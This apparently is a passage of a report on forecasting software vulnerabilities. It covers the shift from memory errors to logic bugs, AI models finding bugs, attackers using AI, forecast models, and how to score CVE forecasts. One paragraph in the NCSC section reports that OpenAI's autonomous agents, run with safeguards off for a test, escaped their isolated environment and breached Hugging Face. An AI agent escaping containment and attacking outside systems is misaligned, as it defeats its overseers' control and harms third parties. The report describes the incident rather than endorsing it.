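Between 2019 and 2024, flaws other than memory errors rose from 24% to 76% of the total, and their number rose by at least 60%. Most of the rise in share came from the fall in memory errors. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70 while memory errors fell to 36, the other flaws would still have made up 66% of the total, so growth in their number added only the remaining 10 percentage points.

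The growth was also uneven. Other flaws fell by a quarter between 2022 and 2024 on Google's projection, but hardly changed on the higher count, which comes from The Hacker News' later report of fewer than 50.

The projection affects the result much more than rounding does. Google made the projection partway through 2024, when the 24% could only describe the flaws fixed so far. The calculation assumes that this share and the count cover the same flaws. The bulletins behind the earlier counts also omit flaws rated below high severity. Memory errors tend to get higher ratings, so the split probably understates the number of other flaws.

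"Other" is also broader than "logic bug" in the usual sense. It includes injection flaws, which general-purpose tools can often detect.

More code could explain the whole increase. In Google's simulation, which uses inputs similar to Android's, the codebase doubles every six years, so it grows by 78% in five. If the number of other flaws per line stayed constant, 70 would have become about 125, which is between the two estimates for 2024. For a similar product, a forecaster could reasonably assume that logic bugs increase in proportion to the code, before adjusting for better search.

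### Why automated tools missed logic bugs

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules that belong to one program, such as a voting system's rule that each person votes once. A compiler or sanitizer can enforce memory safety in every program because the rule never changes, but it can enforce the voting rule only if someone writes it down.

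Ordinary fuzzing can find logic bugs once somebody has built an automatic check for the rule that the bugs break. Drescher's team chose the rule in modern browsers that each website's data must stay in its own process. They built two checks for it into the browsers and ran a fuzzer, which found four bugs in Chrome and Firefox. However, people have to choose each rule and build a check for it, and a large program has many rules.

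A language model can do part of that work by guessing the rules. For a paper presented at a 2025 workshop, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators built an agent that read the names, comments and documentation in existing code, inferred how the code should behave, and wrote tests to check whether it did. The agent looked for all kinds of bugs, not only security flaws.

### Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs

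Anthropic's December 2026 experiment measured how much of the problem a model can now handle alone. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that developers disclosed and fixed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from image-png, a Rust image library, and four from the compression libraries zstd and Brotli.

Pogorelec reports that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix, but not the fix. In blind trials the model had to work out which rule the program broke, while in informed trials the researchers told it the rule. They ran each method three times on each bug, and the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any of those inputs made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently.

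| Method | What the model did | Found blind | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Read the code as an agent and tested its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | Tried to argue that the code was correct and looked at where the argument failed | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | Directed a tool that works out which inputs lead to which results | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | Helped a fuzzer to generate and check inputs | 0 | 1 |

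The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates the tool's contribution, because the model found those bugs while reading the source code and the tool confirmed only two of them.

Code review missed ten bugs without the rule and one with it. The main difficulty was therefore knowing what the program was supposed to do, rather than spotting the mistake afterwards. The rule barely helped fuzzing, perhaps because, as Drescher notes, logic bugs mainly appear in rare edge cases that generated inputs seldom reach.

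The test was easier than a real search in one important way. The grader could check guesses against the fixed version, so the model could submit a thousand without anyone having to read them. A maintainer who receives a thousand reports has no fixed version to check them against. The researchers also assumed that any input that triggered a bug reflected a correct understanding of it, so a lucky guess would have counted.

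The sample is also small, and finding 11 of 21 bugs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 74%. The four projects are a favourable choice too, since a database or an image decoder has a fairly clear right answer for each input. But whether an employee should be able to open a file may depend on a company policy that appears nowhere in the code. Google's threat analysts say leading models still struggle with complex authorisation rules in business software.

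### Progress across models, and what models remember

The researchers repeated the blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, found one bug, and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, found 15. Sonnet is a smaller class of model than Mythos, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of a larger one. Comparing models of the same class is fairer. According to Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, Claude Opus 4.5 found five bugs and the newer Opus 5.5 found 13.

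Some of the improvement could come from memory, since the bugs were public and a model trained after a fix appeared may have read about it. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it any code. Antipov reports that the newer models do remember some of them, so the scores overstate the progress. If four of Mythos 5.2's 15 finds came from memory (the four is a made-up number for illustration), it would have found 11 of the other 17, or 65%. That would still be far above the earlier models' results.

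Bugs that nobody had reported are better evidence, because a model can't remember them. In the old versions of the four projects, the models found 316 bugs besides the 21 in the test. Developers already knew of 189 or had fixed them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. In other software, Anthropic reported these new findings:

| System | New findings |
|---|---|
| The part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before they run there (the eBPF verifier) | More than 100 |
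| Rust compiler | Several dozen |
| macOS | 1 |
| Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips | 1 |

These counts are a lower bound on what the methods can find, though developers may still reject some of the 127. Even so, about 40% of the extra bugs in the four projects were new to people who had been fixing those programs for years.

Lebar (2026), an engineer outside Anthropic, describes a similar experience with compilers in *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*. He spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind Rust and many C and C++ programs. Many were miscompiles, where the compiler produces a program that doesn't do what its source code specifies. Lebar's early trials with a newer model suggested that the cost per serious bug had fallen to perhaps a fifth of what it was, though he stresses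 that this is very uncertain.

### How long logic bugs will stay hard to find

Logic bugs are mostly no longer hard to find automatically in software whose correct behavior is clearly defined. Leading models can infer enough of the rules to find at least half of a set of known bugs on which fuzzing failed, so developers can no longer count on such bugs staying hidden because fuzzers miss them. A forecast that assumes logic bugs will be found at the rates fuzzers achieved will be wrong within the first year.

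Confirmation will probably improve more slowly than discovery, because a logic bug is only a bug if the maintainers accept the rule that the code is said to break. They may well not, given that curl rejected 19 of the first 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Faisal reports that Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who is not a Rust expert, had Rust developers check one of the compiler findings before he filed it, and that more candidates are waiting for the same check.

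The gap between the blind and informed results suggests an advantage for defenders, because a software maker can give the model its own rules while an outsider has to guess them. The advantage is smaller for open-source projects with good public documentation, and it shrinks as models get better at guessing. Makers who have never written their rules down don't get this advantage, and that is probably the usual case for less widely used software.

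### When the mix of found flaws changes

The flaws people find in old C and C++ code may remain mostly memory errors for a while, because AI searches have concentrated on that kind of bug. About 70% of the open-source CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard in early November were memory errors, close to the historical share.

Suppose a product starts with 700 latent memory-safety bugs and 300 logic bugs. Developers write all new code in Rust, which adds 100 logic bugs a year and, for simplicity, no memory-safety bugs. Searchers find 40% of the latent memory-safety bugs each year. As models improve, searchers find 10% of the logic bugs in the first year, 20% in the second, and 40% in each later year.

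| Illustration (invented numbers) | Memory errors found | Logic bugs found | Logic bugs as a share of those found | Logic bugs left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 280 | 40 | 13% | 360 |
| Year 2 | 168 | 92 | 35% | 368 |
| Year 3 | 101 | 187 | 65% | 281 |
| Year 4 | 60 | 152 | 72% | 229 |
| Year 5 | 36 | 132 | 78% | 197 |

Logic bugs make up a larger share of the flaws found each year, but the number found peaks in year 3 and the number left in the product peaks in year 2. By year 5 the product has about a third fewer logic bugs than at the start, so someone who saw only the rising share would wrongly think the problem was getting steadily worse.

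The result depends on the searchers keeping pace with new code. If the discovery rate for logic bugs stayed at 10%, about 550 would remain after five years, over 80% more than at the start.

### What attackers have used

The first zero-day that Google believes an attacker developed with AI was a logic bug. According to Google's May 2026 report, criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems through a web browser. The flaw let them bypass two-factor authentication because a developer had built a mistaken assumption of trust into the program. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' code probably interfered with their use of the exploit.

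An attacker still needed a valid user name and password. That lowers the severity less than it may seem, because two-factor authentication is meant to protect people whose passwords have been stolen.

Google was highly confident that AI was involved because of the code's style, including textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe the attackers had used its own model, Gemini. Only careless attackers leave such traces, so the lack of other confirmed cases is weak evidence that others are rare. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, thinks there are probably many more.

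A single case can't establish which class of flaw attackers will prefer, and they are evidently using AI to look for both logic flaws and memory-safety bugs. The same report describes a group that gave a model a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which can help it notice logic flaws it might otherwise overlook. By contrast, the suspected Chinese group that researched TP-Link firmware asked Gemini to act as an expert in C and C++ programs.

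A memory-safe language would not have prevented the BeyondTrust flaw, because command injection doesn't corrupt memory. But the flaw is a poor example of a hard-to-find logic bug, since the rule that a program shouldn't run a stranger's input as a command is nearly universal and testers can check for it automatically. A forecaster who predicts the share of attacks that use "logic bugs" should say whether injection counts as one, because that choice could change the answer more than several years of migration.

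Content management systems such as WordPress also made up a third of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue. Attacks without memory errors were already common before AI, so some of the predicted shift has already happened in web software. The shift will be more visible in operating systems, browsers and devices.

### Are memory errors worse?

Google's data support the usual reply to worries about logic bugs, which is that a memory error gives an attacker more. In 2022, memory errors were 36% of the flaws in Android's bulletins but 86% of the critical ones. Comparing the two classes flaw by flaw gives:

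(0.86 / 0.36) / (0.14 / 0.64) ≈ 11

A memory error was thus about 11 times as likely as another flaw to be critical, and about 14 times as likely to be remotely exploitable.

The gap in actual attacks was narrower. Memory errors made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were confirmed to have used over the preceding few years, while their share of all flaws fell from 76% to 36%. A memory error was hardly more likely than another flaw to be used if the comparison is 76%, about three times as likely at the midpoint of 56%, and about six times as likely at 36%. Severity ratings describe what an attacker could do with a flaw, while the record of attacks also depends on which flaws were easy to find and reliable to use.

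A forecaster can test the reply on Android's totals by counting each memory error as several other flaws.

| One memory error counts as | 2019 | 2024, Google's projection | 2024, if the count was 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 other flaw | 293 | 150 | 208 |
| 3 other flaws | 739 | 222 | 308 |
| 11 other flaws | 2,523 | 510 | 708 |

The weighted total fell in every case, by between 29% and 80%. On the least favourable count for 2024, Android's risk would have risen only if a memory error were at most half as harmful as another flaw. The shift clearly lowered the risk, although fuzzing and hardening account for some of the drop.

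The benefit of a rewrite is less certain for code that people have already searched well. In the earlier illustration, a million lines of well-searched C++ still had 178 memory errors, and a line-by-line port removed about 151 of them. Bun's port introduced 19 known regressions in 535,496 original lines, or about 35 per million. Not all of those are security flaws, but the port would be worthwhile even if they were. After two years of AI scanning, though, the same C++ has only 37 memory errors left, and a port would remove about 31. A port that added 35 logic bugs per million lines would then be worthwhile only if memory errors were more harmful than logic bugs.

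The weight can also change, because memory tagging and similar protections make memory errors harder to exploit but do little about logic bugs. If tagging stops attackers from using 90% of memory errors on a device (the illustrative value used earlier), a weight of 11 drops to about 1. The macOS bug that Anthropic found let any local user take full control of the machine, and according to Antipov, newer hardware protections for memory don't stop it.

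Google found that flaws discovered by AI more often allow remote code execution, but this can't settle the question because both memory errors and command injection can lead to it.

For old devices without protections, a weight of 3 is a reasonable starting point, with a range of 1 to 11. For a current phone or browser, 1 is a better estimate.

### Code that AI writes

AI is also producing a lot of new code, and in a memory-safe language nearly all the flaws in it will be logic bugs. Well-reviewed Rust has about 1 memory-safety flaw per million lines. The number of new logic bugs depends on three things:

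new logic bugs per year = lines written × logic bugs per line × share that review misses

If AI triples the number of lines a team writes and nothing else changes, new logic bugs also triple. To cancel that out, the team has to catch two-thirds of the bugs it would previously have missed. In general, if output grows by a factor of g, review has to catch a share of 1 − 1/g of those bugs.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of whether AI review could manage this. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of 21 bugs unaided, or 71%, which would offset a 3.5-fold increase in code. When told the rules, the older Mythos 5 found 20 of 21 by code review, which would offset a 21-fold increase. Both figures are optimistic, since some of the bugs may have been in the training data and the grader confirmed the findings. With only 21 bugs, the true unaided rate could be as low as 48%, which would offset only a doubling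 of code. Still, the comparison suggests that a team that writes down its rules before asking a model for a review could add code several times faster without adding more logic bugs.

Bun's port is an unusually well-documented case of AI-written Rust from 2026. It has 19 known regressions in about 780,000 lines, or 24 per million. That is probably a low estimate for new software, because the model had a working program to copy and a thorough test suite to pass. Bun's October release fixed another 166 issues. If the port had caused all of them, which is unlikely, the rate would be about 240 per million lines. Neither figure measures how many of the bugs an attacker could use.

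Ubuntu's Rust commands accumulated 44 CVEs, even though they are a rewrite of tools whose correct behaviour has been settled for decades. New applications have no such model to imitate. When a developer gives an AI system a two-sentence request for a feature, nobody may have decided who should be allowed to use it, in which case neither a human nor an AI reviewer has a rule to check the code against.

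If a team uses AI to write code but reviews it as before, a forecaster could assume that new logic bugs grow in proportion to the number of lines. If the team also has AI review every change against written rules, a reasonable first guess is half that many, with a range from a tenth to the full number.

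## Putting a forecast together and scoring it

Combining the estimates for ageing, discovery, rewriting and patching gives the number of flaws open to attackers on an average machine at a chosen date. In the two invented systems below, the time owners take to install fixes affects the result the most, or nearly the most.

### The procedure

1. Choose one system, one group of its users and one date. "Android phones" is too broad, because phones that get fixes within a week and phones that get none need separate forecasts.
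2. Estimate the latent memory-safety flaws. Sort the C and C++ code by age, then multiply the lines in each age band by the density of new code and by the share of flaws that the decay formula, including its allowance for hidden flaws, leaves at that age. Estimate logic bugs separately.
3. Set a discovery rate for today's tools, not the tools behind the published lifetimes.
4. Add rewriting to the rate of removal, and leave out flaws that a protection blocks on the machines that have it.
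5. Add the flaws that developers introduce in new code each year.
6. Apply the wait before owners install fixes, and add the flaws that attackers find first.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one formula:

latent flaws after T years = a/R + (N − a/R) × e^(−R × T)

N is the number of latent flaws today, and a is the number added each year. R is the yearly removal rate. It equals the discovery rate r plus the share of old code rewritten each year times the share of flaws that a rewrite eliminates. The stock of flaws settles at a/R, where removals equal additions.

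Step 6 turns that stock into open flaws:

open flaws per machine = r × latent flaws × (w + p × y)

Here w is the average number of years between a public fix and its installation, p is the share of flaws that attackers find first, and y is how many years attackers can use such a flaw before a fix exists. Nobody has a good current value for y. The RAND study's estimate of 6.9 years predates AI search, which has made rediscovery more common, so the examples use one year.

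### A phone platform and a network appliance

The phone platform's developers write most new code in Rust. The appliance is a firewall with an old C core, and its owners take about seven months on average to install a fix.

| Input (all invented) | Phone platform | Network appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Old C and C++ | 2 MLOC aged 2 years, 4 MLOC aged 6, 6 MLOC aged 12 | 1 MLOC aged 5 years, 3 MLOC aged 12 |
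| Memory-safety flaws in new C or C++ | 300 per MLOC | 300 per MLOC |
| Mean lifetime under older methods | 2.5 years | 9 years |
| Hidden share | 10% | 10% |
| New code each year | 2 MLOC of Rust, 0.2 MLOC of C++ | 0.1 MLOC of C |
| Discovery rate, memory-safety flaws | 0.5 a year | 0.1 a year, then 0.3 from the first day of the forecast |
| Logic bugs | 800 latent, 150 new each year | 200 latent, 20 new each year |
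| Discovery rate, logic bugs | 0.3 a year | 0.05 a year, then 0.15 |
| Old code rewritten each year | 2%, with 15% of flaws surviving | None |
| Average wait for an installed fix | 0.15 years | 0.58 years |
| Share attackers find first | 5% | 20% |

The phone's two-year-old C++ began with 600 memory-safety flaws, of which 303 remain by the decay formula. The six-year-old code still has 218 of its 1,200 and the oldest code 193 of its 1,800, for a total of 714. New C++ adds 60 flaws a year and new Rust adds 2. The removal rate is 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.85, or 0.517, so the total falls towards 62 / 0.517, or about 120.

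After three years, the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities is 120 + 594 × e^(−1.551), or 246, and people are finding 123 a year. Each is open for 0.15 years after its fix, and the 5% that attackers find first are also open for a year before it. About 25 are therefore open on the average phone at any moment.

| Open flaws on the average machine (illustration) | December 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
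|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, memory-safety flaws | 71 | 47 | 25 | 16 |
| Phone, logic bugs | 48 | 43 | 37 | 34 |
| Phone, total | 119 | 91 | 62 | 50 |
| Appliance, memory-safety flaws | 38 | 91 | 60 | 44 |
| Appliance, logic bugs | 8 | 22 | 21 | 19 |
| Appliance, total | 46 | 113 | 81 | 63 |

Each figure is rounded separately. The phone starts with far more open flaws than the appliance but has fewer within a year. Its main problem changes from memory errors to logic bugs before 2029, while memory errors still make up about 70% of the appliance's open flaws in 2031. The appliance's open flaws increase before they decrease because AI triples the number of flaws found in its code and every fix is still delayed by seven months.

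The model uses one discovery rate for all memory-safety flaws, although tools probably find the ordinary ones much faster than the hidden ones. It also assumes that attackers can reach every flaw, so its totals are more useful for comparing dates and systems than for counting the ways an attacker could get in. On a phone with memory tagging that blocks 90% of memory errors, the 2029 total would be 40 instead of 62.

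### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and recalculates the total for December 2029. Where the two systems need different ranges, the phone's range comes first.

| Input | Range tried | Phone (62) | Appliance (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 18 days to 6 months; 2 months to a year | 31 to 170 | 38 to 124 |
| Flaws per MLOC in new C and C++ | 150 to 600 | 50 to 86 | 51 to 141 |
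| Share attackers find first | 2% to 20%; 10% to 40% | 53 to 108 | 71 to 102 |
| Hidden share | 0% to 40% | 55 to 82 | 73 to 103 |
| New logic bugs each year | Half to double | 53 to 80 | 78 to 87 |
| Discovery rates | Half; double | 49; 59 | 57; 86 |
| Old code rewritten each year | 0% to 10% | 63 to 58 | 81 to 69 |

The wait affects the phone's forecast more than anything else does. The starting density matters about as much as the wait in the appliance's forecast, but only the maker can check the density, while an owner can measure the wait from update records.

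The discovery rate has little effect by 2029, because a faster search finds more flaws early and leaves fewer for later. The effect is larger in the short run, where doubling both of the phone's rates raises its 2027 total from 91 to 126. A one-year forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI is mostly speeding up the discovery of flaws that earlier methods would have found anyway or finding flaws those methods would have missed, and this is the question with the least evidence.

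If the appliance's maker wrote all new code in Rust from now on, the 2029 total would fall from 81 to 67. If owners halved their wait instead, it would fall to 51.

### Five kinds of system

The directions below are for open flaws on a typical machine, relative to December 2026. They are judgements based on the two worked systems and the evidence in earlier sections. The last column gives the probability that the 2029 direction is right.

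| Kind of system | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | Main class of flaw | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrating platform | Level or down | Down | Down | Memory errors at first, logic bugs by 2029 | 70% |
| Heavily scanned C++ product | Up | Down | Down | Memory errors | 60% |
| Small C library, counted in the products that include it | Up | Up | Level | Memory errors | 60% |
| Device that is rarely updated | Up | Up | Up | Memory errors, with command injection in web interfaces | 90% |
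| Application in a memory-safe language | Up | Up | Level | Logic bugs | 50% |

The forecast for the device gets the highest confidence because uninstalled fixes keep adding to its total however fast new flaws are found. The heavily scanned product gets only 60% because later searches of Firefox and curl have not yet found fewer flaws than earlier ones. For the application, better AI review could offset the effect of the extra code that AI writes, and there is almost no data on which effect is larger.

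### How FIRST's forecasts fared

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of CVEs each year. In February 2026 it predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025.

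The year's CVE count may still end outside FIRST's interval. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months. CVE.ICU's later figure implies about 540 more a day since then, and at that pace the year would finish near 123,000. The total would stay inside the interval only if publication slowed by more than a fifth.

FIRST's median forecast looked accurate in spring. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 20,293 CVEs from January to April, and a third of the median is about 19,800. He reports a 46% overshoot, but he measures it against a lower series that totals 43,757 for the year. He traced most of the growth to record-keeping. GitHub was giving CVE numbers to older advisories that had none, and its count rose from 785 in the same months of 2025 to 4,313.

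That explanation was sound for the spring but failed as a forecast. Gamblin's revised forecast for the year was 65,632 CVEs, and FIRST's mid-year revision was about 66,000, according to Trend Micro (2026). The security company DefectDojo reported in *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September* that the count passed 66,000 that month. By then something besides record-keeping was pushing it up. Old advisories on GitHub can hardly account for the roughly 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs that notable organisations disclosed in June, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

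FIRST's forecast for 2025 also came out low. Computer Weekly describes it as accurate, but the final total of 49,972 reached the upper end of the range on the last day of the year. FIRST has since changed its method to allow lopsided intervals. Its February median for 2027 was 51,018, according to ITPro (2026). That is about half the 2026 total so far, so it is a poor starting point for a forecast.

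### How the NCSC's forecasts fared

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attaches a standard probability word to each judgement. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws in systems without the latest fixes, and shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation. Both judgements are holding up, given Google's n-day figures and the drop in VulnCheck's median time to exploitation. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future who puts the average time to exploitation at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. VulnCheck's median is 80 days, so the two companies measure different things, but both numbers fell.

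The assessment's judgement most at risk of being wrong is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another AI company, Hugging Face. Bloomberg reported that the breach took a matter of hours. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for a test and meant the agents to stay in an isolated environment. It is arguable whether a breach by agents that escaped a test counts as an attack, and the assessment has no rule for deciding. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, so the forecast would not be a gross error even if such an attack happened by 2027.

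Newer NCSC warnings have been quicker to test. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that in May 2026 the agency told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. Microsoft set monthly records for fixes in June and July. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that in June the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted that hackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale by 2028.

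In November Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with discovery. Horne's warning will be hard to score, because that requires a data source for "incidents" and a number for "unprecedented".

### Scoring a forecast

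A forecast that somebody can score consists of a question with a yes-or-no answer, a named source, a date for reading that source, and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability given to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a completely certain but wrong forecast scores 1. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

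Suppose someone had used FIRST's interval in February 2026 to forecast whether the year would bring more than 100,000 CVEs. Both ends of the interval differ from the median by a factor of 1.98, so the forecast is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. A bell curve on that scale gives a 10.5% chance of passing 100,000. Abdullahi (2026) confirmed in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* on 18 November that the total had passed that number, so the score is (0.105 − 1)², or 0.80.

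One bad score is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since events with a 10.5% chance should happen about one time in ten. Forecasters should average their scores over many questions and compare the result with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will look like this year.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Saying 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30.

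### Questions that public data could settle

Nobody publishes how many machines have installed each fix, so no public source measures exposure directly. The questions below test parts of the calculation instead, and two of them need new sources. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks CVEs down by severity and reporting organisation, so GitHub's old advisories can be counted separately. Zero Day Clock counts the flaws that several catalogues list as exploited. It had 674 for the first eight months of 2026, a rate of about 1,000 a year.

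| Question | Source and reading date | What it tests | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the organisations in Emberson's count disclose more than 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2027? | Epoch AI, 31 July 2027 | Whether AI is draining the stock | 75% |
| Will catalogues list more than 1,500 newly exploited flaws in 2027? | Zero Day Clock, 31 January 2028 | Whether attacks follow discovery | 45% |
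| Will the average age of curl vulnerabilities published in 2027 exceed eight years? | curl's own list, which gives the first affected version, 31 January 2028 | The share of hidden flaws | 70% |
| Will memory errors be under half of the CVEs on Anthropic's open-source dashboard? | The dashboard, 1 December 2027 | The shift to logic bugs | 40% |

The probabilities are judgements made in December 2026. Each question also needs a rule for what happens if its source closes or changes its method, and the simplest rule is to cancel the question. The choice of source can decide the answer. For 2025, FIRST's team counted 49,972 CVEs and CVE.ICU counted 48,150, so the answer to a question about passing 49,000 would have depended on which count it used.

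### Errors that spoil these forecasts

The most common mistake is to treat the number of disclosed vulnerabilities as a measure of danger. Gamblin called a CVE actionable if attackers had already used it or a standard model estimated its chance of exploitation at more than 10%. He expected only 47 of GitHub's next 7,773 CVEs to meet that definition. Notes from a July 2026 CVE Program meeting likewise record that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean greater risk.

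The opposite mistake is to treat the extra volume as harmless. In August, Garrity told Bressers (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. But Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by November. It had added 495 by the end of June. If both figures count the same thing, the monthly pace more than doubled. The exploited share stayed at about 1.4% throughout, but the total grew much larger.

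Forecasters can also mistake a fall in share for an equal fall in number. Trend Micro notes that the share of CVEs rated critical has roughly halved. But disclosures in the first half of the year ran nearly 50% ahead of 2025, so the number of critical flaws would have fallen by only about a quarter. If total disclosures had doubled, the number would not have fallen at all.

Changes in who may issue CVE numbers can look like changes in software. According to Zero Day Clock, wider numbering rights raised the count of published CVEs but not the count of exploited ones, so it never calculates the ratio of the two. GitHub's count rose more than fivefold, while the count from Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins, fell by 43%. The total can therefore hide large shifts between kinds of software. curl's decision to handle minor flaws in public may also change its numbers.

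Android's results apply poorly to organisations that lack Google's reviewers, fuzzing and control over updates. If the invented phone platform had the appliance's wait and share of flaws found first by attackers, its 2029 total would rise from 62 to 241, with the same code and migration to Rust. A hospital or factory that cites Android's falling share of memory-safety flaws should check its own update records before expecting a similar result.
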